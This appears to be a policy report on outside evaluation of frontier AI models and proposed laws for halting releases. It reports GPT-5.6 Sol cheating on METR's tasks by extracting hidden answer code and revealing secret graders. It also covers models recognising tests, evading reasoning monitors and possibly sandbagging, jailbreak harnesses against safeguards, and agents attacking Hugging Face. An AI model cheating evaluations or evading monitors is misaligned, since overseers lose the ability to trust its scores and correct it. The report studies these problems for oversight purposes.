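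Elicitation depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that AISI's testers used a coding agent to build a harness for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards. Once an attack worked, the harness reused it throughout a conversation and across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Testers who only typed in simple prompts could have concluded that the safeguards were much stronger. Results also depend on how many tokens the model can use. In an AISI test of simulated network attacks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI says evaluators should call a score that is still rising a lower bound.

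It also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $100, a success costs $5,000 on average, which a criminal group could easily afford. Reporting only the 2% success rate would make the model look harmless.

Evaluators need to be similarly careful with small samples. A model that succeeds in 26% of attempts will still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures can't rule out a success rate of one in four. By the same standard, 100 failures in a row can't rule out a success rate of 3%.

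### A model that cheated on its test

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and couldn't produce a figure it trusted. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. METR estimates how long people take to do a set of software tasks, mostly by paying experts to attempt them. It then gives the tasks to the model and fits a curve, which one can write as

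p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half.

METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its interim submissions included code that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts.

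| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR couldn't check whether the model could have solved the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it could not have, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. A rule requiring extra safeguards above 48 hours would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol under two of these treatments but not under METR's standard one.

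METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. Other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI abilities both suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. That reasoning was reasonable, but OpenAI had supplied the scores, and extrapolating from the trend would miss a sudden jump. METR warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information.

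In another case, GPT-5.4 first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed successes that came from cheating. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes several apparently successful runs of long tasks in which agents had cheated.

Finding such cases takes time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, then runs each test task six times. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but equipment fails and some tasks need repair. Software and staff then flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. The process takes at least one to two weeks. An evaluator with only the four days SecureBio had for Astra would probably have to cut the review. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated time horizon was either 11 hours or more than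 270, depending on that review.

A lower rate of cheating in a later model would not necessarily mean that the model behaved better. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. An ordinary test before release can't show whether it had, since the evidence is inside the company.

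### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in normal use. It may also sandbag, which means scoring badly on purpose, for example to avoid restrictions. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reason to believe that high scores might lead its developer to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a comparison condition. GPT-5.5 may have no inclination to sandbag, or it may have answered correctly because it suspected a test.

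The problem seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that, according to OpenAI's safety document, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi expects later versions to always suspect a test unless OpenAI changes course. Two models are weak evidence for that prediction, but even a gradual rise in test recognition would distort comparisons between models.

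Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of cases when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 52% of evaluation cases, evaluators will measure a misbehavior rate of 1.9%. If its successor behaves the same way but suspects a test in 95% of cases, they will measure 0.2%. The developer could then report a nearly tenfold improvement in safety even though behavior in ordinary use had not changed.

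In a risk assessment in early 2026, METR gave little weight to benchmarks of what models are inclined to do. It relied more on incidents from real use, the incentives that training creates and the companies' own attempts to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's guidance leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. A funder should therefore be more sceptical of a low rate of bad behaviour in a simulated office than of a high score on a hacking test, where a model is very unlikely to succeed by accident.

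### Leaked questions and tests that run out

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data or web search results. Developers can also train on similar material without seeing the secret questions. *How to game the METR plot* argued that only 14 tasks fell in the range that most affected the results of leading models at the time. Most were hacking puzzles and machine-learning problems, which developers already train on and can buy from suppliers. Solving even one or two more of the 14 would raise a model's estimated result significantly.

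METR has since expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR (2026) reported that this made its estimates more precise, lowering the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for most of the rest.

Models soon outgrew the new set as well. By May 2026 METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. On METR's original chart, the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon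 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. At that pace, a task set that could measure task lengths up to four times as long would last for two doublings, or about eight months.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network without the deliberately planted route that its earlier tests contained. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test did reveal a large jump between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the results to warn businesses. But Zero Energy can't be used to measure how much further the next model has gone, and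 AISI describes its results as a minimum.

For now, evaluators need people who can write hard tasks, and such people are scarce and expensive. AI could in principle write harder tests as fast as models improve, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

### What outsiders can check

METR's time horizons have attracted unusually harsh criticism, partly because so many people cite them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group. In most of the tasks, software grades the answer, mistakes have little consequence and the model never has to interact with anyone else. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on the measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI could handle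 only much shorter tasks on its own.

These are good reasons not to read a time horizon as how much of a job AI can take over, and METR also warns against this. They matter less to a regulator who wants to know whether one model is much more capable than the last.

METR also publishes its data and code, so critics can test their objections. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them. A rule based on how fast models are improving could therefore rely on this data more safely than a rule with a fixed limit in hours. AI wrote nearly all the code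 for the reanalysis, which suggests that this kind of check is becoming easy wherever evaluators release their data.

Developers' own scores are harder to compare over time. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that readers should generally not compare its results with those in earlier safety documents, because its graders, data and policies change. To see a trend, a regulator has to ask the developer to run the new test on older models too. METR ran its new tests on older models when it expanded its tasks.

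OpenAI's guidance would make evaluation reports easier to check. OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring the most a model can do, comparing models or testing safeguards, because each purpose needs a different set-up. To compare models, evaluators should give each one the same tasks, budget and scoring. To find a model's limit, they should use the best harness they can build for it. Reports should also describe how evaluators looked for cheating, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging, and how any confirmed cases affected the score. The advice is sound, but OpenAI's own models are among those being tested, and its guidance allows evaluators to leave out details for security or confidentiality. OpenAI also asks evaluators to use its own coding tool for at least a baseline run.

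Evaluations will leave some questions unanswered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and let evaluators issue a formal finding of "insufficient evidence". Developers could then no longer improve their results by withholding records, as long as customers and regulators didn't treat this finding as a pass.

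### Writing down the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind any claim that tests show a model is safe. Outside experts would review the developers' arguments for those assumptions. For an existing model, a developer would have to argue that it has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, that its test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and that it has got the model to show its full ability in testing.

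Claims about future models need more assumptions. Developers often plan to watch for a milder warning ability and stop when it appears. This works only if the warning ability always comes before the dangerous one, and early enough for a test to catch it. Suppose the warning ability appears at a third of the effective computing (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) needed for the dangerous one. Developers then have six months between the two if effective computing grows ninefold a year (9^0.5 = 3), and three months if it grows 81-fold, the rate in the earlier example of doubled AI progress. In the three-month case, the whole warning period could fall between two of the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports.

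Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. They also think nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions for AI systems that act on their own, so their rule could amount to an immediate halt for frontier models. A government unwilling to go that far could still require developers to list their assumptions. Writing an assumption down gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge, and it helped OpenAI see which part of its safety argument had failed in September. To discourage boilerplate, regulators could ask developers to name, for each assumption, a result that would prove it wrong.

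### Testing and inspecting the evaluators

Stosz and colleagues (2025) set out minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues draw on that work in discussing access, deadlines and conflicts of interest. Such conditions make good work possible, but a team with 20 business days and full access can still design a bad test.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose testing the evaluators, as forensic laboratories test their analysts. Where possible, evaluators would not know which cases were exercises. For AI, an examiner could train ten models with a hidden ability or bad habit, mix them with ordinary ones and see how many the evaluator finds. The share found would estimate s, the probability that determines how much a clean report is worth. This estimate might be too high, because planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in normal training.

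They also suggest a professional certificate that must be renewed regularly, modelled on qualifications for privacy specialists. A certificate is easier to administer than a blind test, but it may show only that someone has learned the accepted methods. Nobody has yet established criteria for certifying AI evaluators or an institution to certify them. Each certificate should cover a specific kind of evaluation, so that a firm qualified to assess AI classroom tutors isn't automatically qualified to assess cyberattacks.

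A bad method can give a meaningless answer even when a skilled evaluator applies it perfectly. American nuclear regulators deal with this by comparing the predictions of reactor models with experimental results. AI regulators could compare evaluators' predictions with what happened after release. If evaluators predicted from a safeguards test that attackers would need weeks to get through, and hobbyists did it in an afternoon, the regulator should stop accepting that test.

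The last check is to inspect finished work. America's audit regulator reviews parts of selected audits, and Kalkar and colleagues want the same for AI evaluations. Inspectors would examine a random sample of evaluations, plus those with the highest stakes and those that drew credible complaints. They would accept the work, accept it with corrections or declare it seriously deficient. Evaluators would redo unsupported work at their own expense, and those that failed repeatedly would get no new assignments.

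If inspectors chose one evaluation in five at random, the share that researchers rechecked in Gujarat, an evaluator with two bad reports in a year would have a 36% chance of getting caught (1 − 0.8²). After three such years, the chance would be 74%. Inspectors can't rerun an evaluation if the developer has deleted the version of the model that was tested, so a law or contract should require the developer to keep it, perhaps for two years.

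Outsiders already do some inspections of this kind, but only by invitation. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's methods for testing its gpt-oss models. The developers could choose which work to submit, so these reviews don't give the protection that a random sample would.

### Whether legal duties should wait

Given these problems, lawmakers could reasonably wait for better methods before requiring evaluation. If a 2025 law had set a limit in hours using METR's time horizon, it would have relied on a measure that METR could no longer apply reliably to the best models a year later. Witkin worries that flawed research wins expert support because it looks rigorous, and writing such research into law would make it harder to abandon.

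Others expect a legal duty to evaluate models to improve methods, because developers would have to pay for evaluations and evaluators would compete to do them well. But Gujarat's long-standing audit duty had produced a market in cheap, often false reports, so it would be risky to rely on this. Methods for testing AI have also improved without much legal pressure, as METR's longer tasks and AISI's harder networks show, although models have improved faster.

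Kalkar and colleagues propose a middle position, in which a standards body would separate the questions that evaluators can already answer reliably from those they can't, and duties would expand as methods matured. This would give developers a reason to keep the methods immature, and they control much of the access and money that evaluators need to improve them. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal reverses that incentive, because a developer without good methods would have to stop work until it found some.

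Many useful legal duties don't depend on mature evaluation methods. A law could require developers to keep the models that were tested, give evaluators enough time, and let them publish their budgets, the number of attempts and the effect of any cheating on the score. It could leave numerical limits to a regulator that can change them every few months. For questions that still lack a reliable test, such as whether a model is hiding its intentions, the law could set a date after which the developer has to convince outside reviewers with whatever evidence it has. Developers would then have a reason to pay for better methods before that date.

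## Giving results a say in release decisions

Even a rigorous evaluation prevents no harm if everyone who reads it may ignore it. In May 2026 the White House was considering a federal review that might never block a new model. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. By early December the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, but hiring an auditor doesn't settle what a developer must do when the auditor finds a problem.

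### From a finding to a decision

A law can connect a bad result to a decision in several ways, which differ in who has to prove what.

| Link | What happens after a bad result | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Customers, investors and journalists may react | Critics have to persuade the public that the model is dangerous |
| Required reply | The developer states in writing what it will do | The developer has to explain itself but needn't convince anyone |
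| Notice to a regulator | Officials learn of the result by a deadline | The evaluator has to judge that the risk is serious enough to report |
| Delay | The release waits for a set time or for another test | Nobody, until the time runs out |
| Official's order | A minister or agency suspends the model | The government has to justify the order, often after issuing it |
| Court order | A judge suspends the model | The government has to convince the judge first |
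| Approval before release | The release waits until a regulator agrees | The developer has to show that the model is safe enough |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out the required reply in detail. An independent verification organisation (IVO) would send its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will address the recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that is enough. By day 30, the developer would have to send the IVO's opinion to Commerce. A developer that didn't reply could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. However, the bill sets no fine for rejecting the recommendations, and the model could stay on sale throughout the process.

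Such a reply can still matter in court. If a company declined in writing to fix a fault and the fault then killed people, a jury would probably hold the refusal against it. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm would attach consequences to the other duties in a proposed federal framework. The framework states this liability only as a principle, so lawmakers would still have to write a standard that courts could apply.

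The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. The model in the earlier example has a 20% chance of being dangerous before anyone tests it. A clean result lowers that chance to 2.4% if the test is good and to 15% if it is poor. Suppose a court will suspend a model only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous, while a regulator will approve a release only if the risk is at most 5%. If the model has not been tested, or has passed only the poor test, the court would allow the release and the regulator would hold it back. If the model has passed the good test, both would allow the release.

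A developer that has to worry only about the court therefore has no reason to pay for the good test. It even has a reason to avoid that test, which has an 18% chance of finding the danger, compared with 6% for the poor one. A developer that needs approval has to buy the good test. But the regulator would also hold back every model that got a clean result from the poor test, and 85% of those models would be safe.

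### GPT-5.5 and the unchecked fix

In April 2026, AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. After six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request.

The safeguards mattered a great deal because OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.5 to everyone and rely on them to block dangerous requests from users it hadn't vetted. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged the model nearly as good at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was keeping from the public.

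OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. AISI then tried to check the final version but couldn't because of a configuration problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI released the model anyway, and nobody had the authority to make it wait. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. That may well be true, as Transformer accepted, but the public had only the company's word for it.

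A short, automatic delay would have suited this case. If an outside evaluator reports a serious fault and the developer says it has fixed it, a rule could require the developer to supply a working copy of the final version and wait for a retest, without anyone having to prove that the model was dangerous. A limit of five business days would stop a slow evaluator from holding up the release indefinitely, but the clock should start only when the copy works. At the loss rate guessed earlier, a delay of that length would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $65 million in revenue. The retest should include a search for new attacks, because a fix can block the reported jailbreak and leave similar ones open.

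### The suspension of June 2026

Two months later the US government did stop a release, though not through any evaluation procedure. According to a letter from five senators (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), on 12 June the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked power to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which was later described as a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

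The company and the department then negotiated in private for 18 days. On 26 June some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted all the controls. OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration.

CAISI seems to have tested the suspended technology only days before the order, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do. But according to Transformer, these evaluations appear to have had little influence. The outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access. No law requires the government or a developer to act on CAISI's findings.

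The senators accept that the government may have had a real security concern, but they object that nobody could see the standard it applied. They asked which officials judge a model's risk, whether a company can answer the evidence or appeal, and how the government distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. The last question is hard to answer from the events of 2026. AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 led to no government action, but a narrow jailbreak led to two Anthropic models being taken offline for more than two weeks. The Anthropic models may have been dangerous enough to justify the difference, but outsiders had no published finding they could use to judge that.

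The senators also warn that customers who can't predict such orders may choose Chinese models. They report that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. The rise may have had other causes, but a hospital or bank that suddenly lost its main AI model would have good reason to arrange an alternative.

### Three powers to stop a model

Several proposals would replace this kind of improvisation with a defined power. The narrowest power is in Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act. The table compares it with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

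| | Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | The commerce secretary | A regulator in the Commerce Department |
| What stops the model | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | An imminent catastrophic risk, with the same numerical limits | The lack of an approval |
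| Causes that count | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from the developer's control | These, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and some serious crimes by the model itself | Depends on the standard for approval |
| Who bears the burden | The government | The government | The developer |

Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico first reported in October. Evaluators registered with Commerce would have to report listed kinds of imminent danger within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Commerce would be the only part of the government that could then ask a judge to suspend the model. After what happened in June, Anthropic has an obvious interest in that restriction. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

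Anthropic has since changed its position. On 30 November Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation that would let the government block models deemed unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that slowing down isn't enough and called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

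Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it. Anyone who defied an order could owe up to $10 million a day, slightly more than the $9 million a day that holding back a model might cost Anthropic. A wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

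These rules would have fixed much of what went wrong in June. The secretary could restrict particular users or uses, and would have to tell Congress about an order within three days. But the secretary could overrule the department's under secretary for AI security, and could issue a provisional order with no technical assessment. Courts could review that order only on constitutional grounds until a final one replaced it. Officials could therefore still disregard CAISI's tests, as they apparently did in June.

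The bill would also make this procedure the only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A narrow jailbreak might not qualify, and the government could then cite another security ground and use export controls as before. Anthropic's draft appears to close that gap by barring other agencies from suspending models at all, though this would leave the government fewer options if the judge was slow or wrong.

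The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the FRONTIER Act from the other side, because it would let the government see many incidents but act only on large ones. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The secretary could suspend the model only after finding a risk of harm on the scale the bill defines as catastrophic. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have required a report, but it is much less clear whether it would have justified a suspension.

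The MONITOR Act avoids this problem by requiring approval for each advanced model before release. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, though IVOs rather than government staff would evaluate the models. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports Schiff's argument that voluntary safeguards fail because of "too much profit motive" and because careful companies fall behind. Requiring approval solves this by making every developer wait. The main danger is that an administration could delay a model from a company it disliked by processing the paperwork slowly, even if it found nothing wrong with the model. A deadline and a right of appeal would limit this.

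Two other bills would also create stopping powers. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let the commerce secretary block unacceptably dangerous models and issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a large gap in the bill, which covers only systems offered to others and only incidents outside red-teaming and other structured testing. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but that attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

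### One test result under each bill

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten days. An outside evaluator reports that the model took over a simulated hospital network in six of ten attempts, and that testers got past its safeguards in eight hours. The developer has since changed the safeguards, but the evaluator hasn't tested the new ones. The evaluator estimates a 10% chance that someone will use the released model within a year for a single attack causing $1.5 billion in damage.

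Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would first have to decide whether this danger is imminent. If it reported the danger, Commerce would have to persuade a judge to stop a release because of damage that probably won't happen. The developer would answer that it had already fixed the fault. It could also cite Baker Botts's observation in November that no incident disclosed by a leading developer had caused more than $1 billion in damage. The judge might well refuse, and even one inclined to agree would have to act within ten days, or the model would already be in use.

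The commerce secretary would have an easier task under the FRONTIER Act. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the secretary could argue that only the risk has to be near, not the damage. A provisional order could keep the model from the general public but let vetted security firms use it. The evaluator could test the new safeguards during those weeks. If the safeguards removed the danger, the secretary would have to lift the order.

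But the secretary might never get an urgent warning. An IVO must refer a case within 72 hours only if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk *and* fails the bill's comparison of benefits with risks. A 10% chance of $1.5 billion in damage is an expected loss of $150 million, and a popular model could easily bring larger benefits. The IVO could therefore list the weakness in its ordinary report without making an emergency referral. Even after a referral, the secretary could do nothing and wouldn't have to explain why.

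Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval until the missing test provided evidence that the new safeguards worked, so the developer would want to get a working copy to the evaluator that day. The release might slip by a week or several months, depending on the standard for approval and the regulator's workload.

The secretary's emergency power and Anthropic's draft both cover models that a developer uses only inside the company. A rule that requires approval only before release would not cover them, even though an internal prototype was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

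### The argument that evaluation does harm

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, think evaluation has made the world less safe. They argue that it can prevent a disaster only where the law requires independent testing and forces developers to act on alarming results. When they made this argument, they saw no such laws and knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted. Evaluation had still become the favourite project of people who want to work between technical research and policy, and the campaigners thought it was drawing money and talent away from the fight for the laws that would make it useful.

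They also object that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. In 2023 leading AI experts warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they still disagree about how likely this is, when it could happen and how to prevent it. The campaigners conclude that a company should have to prove beyond doubt that its research won't kill everyone. Evaluators accept that development will continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. They admit their tests can't establish that a model is safe, so charities and government bodies have to search for danger while the developer carries on.

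Finally, the campaigners argue that evaluation gives developers credibility and works as publicity for them. Developers decide who gets access, when and on what terms, and evaluators advertise these companies as partners. Staff move between the two. The public assumes that somebody independent is watching, and takes the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that nothing is urgent. Even an accurate report that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may do harm if it makes a politician complacent. The campaigners would rather spend the money on telling lawmakers and the public about extinction risk.

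Defenders of evaluation answer that laws and testing methods have to develop together. Legislators are reluctant to require something that nobody knows how to do, and making an existing practice compulsory is easier than inventing one. American drug regulation grew this way. Companies once sold medicines with no federal review, and Congress added powers over several decades. Manufacturers did not have to prove that a new drug was effective, as well as safe, until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

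Events in 2026 support this reply. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) took up the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that a law should require them everywhere. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a practice that METR helped define in 2023.

Evaluation now has some legal backing. California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's will follow in January 2027, as Tam explains in *United States*, while Illinois's audits begin in 2028. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The American laws contain no comparable power, and at most a state can penalise a developer for breaking a rule that the developer wrote for itself.

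The claim that outside evaluations don't stop models has held up better. OpenAI held back a model in September after poor results in safety evaluations, but nobody outside the company could have made it do so. In June the government had the power to stop Anthropic's models and apparently paid little attention to its own evaluators. Outside findings have led developers to repair safeguards, as with GPT-5.5. Those repairs are useful but much less than these campaigners want.

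Their complaint about the burden of proof is correct for most current arrangements, but the law, not the evaluators, sets that burden. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that high-risk systems demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Under that rule, developers would need more evaluation than they do now. If no test can show that a model is safe, a strict version of the rule would amount to a ban. The campaigners would welcome that, while others would see it as a reason to accept a less demanding standard.

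It is much harder to show that evaluation takes resources from campaigning. Leicht pointed out that some donors pay for both. Some evaluation organisations also campaign. The Associated Press reports that Nat Purser's employer, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. And people who are good at designing tests may not be good at persuading legislators.

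The charge that evaluators lend developers credibility is the hardest to answer. Defenders point out that expertise is scarce and that financial regulators also hire from the banks they supervise, but a bank can't choose its supervisor or decide how long an inspection lasts. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, yet many people probably heard only that METR had tested the model. Evaluators could reduce this misunderstanding by stating at the top of every report whether anyone had to act on the result, and what the developer did about the serious problems in the previous report.
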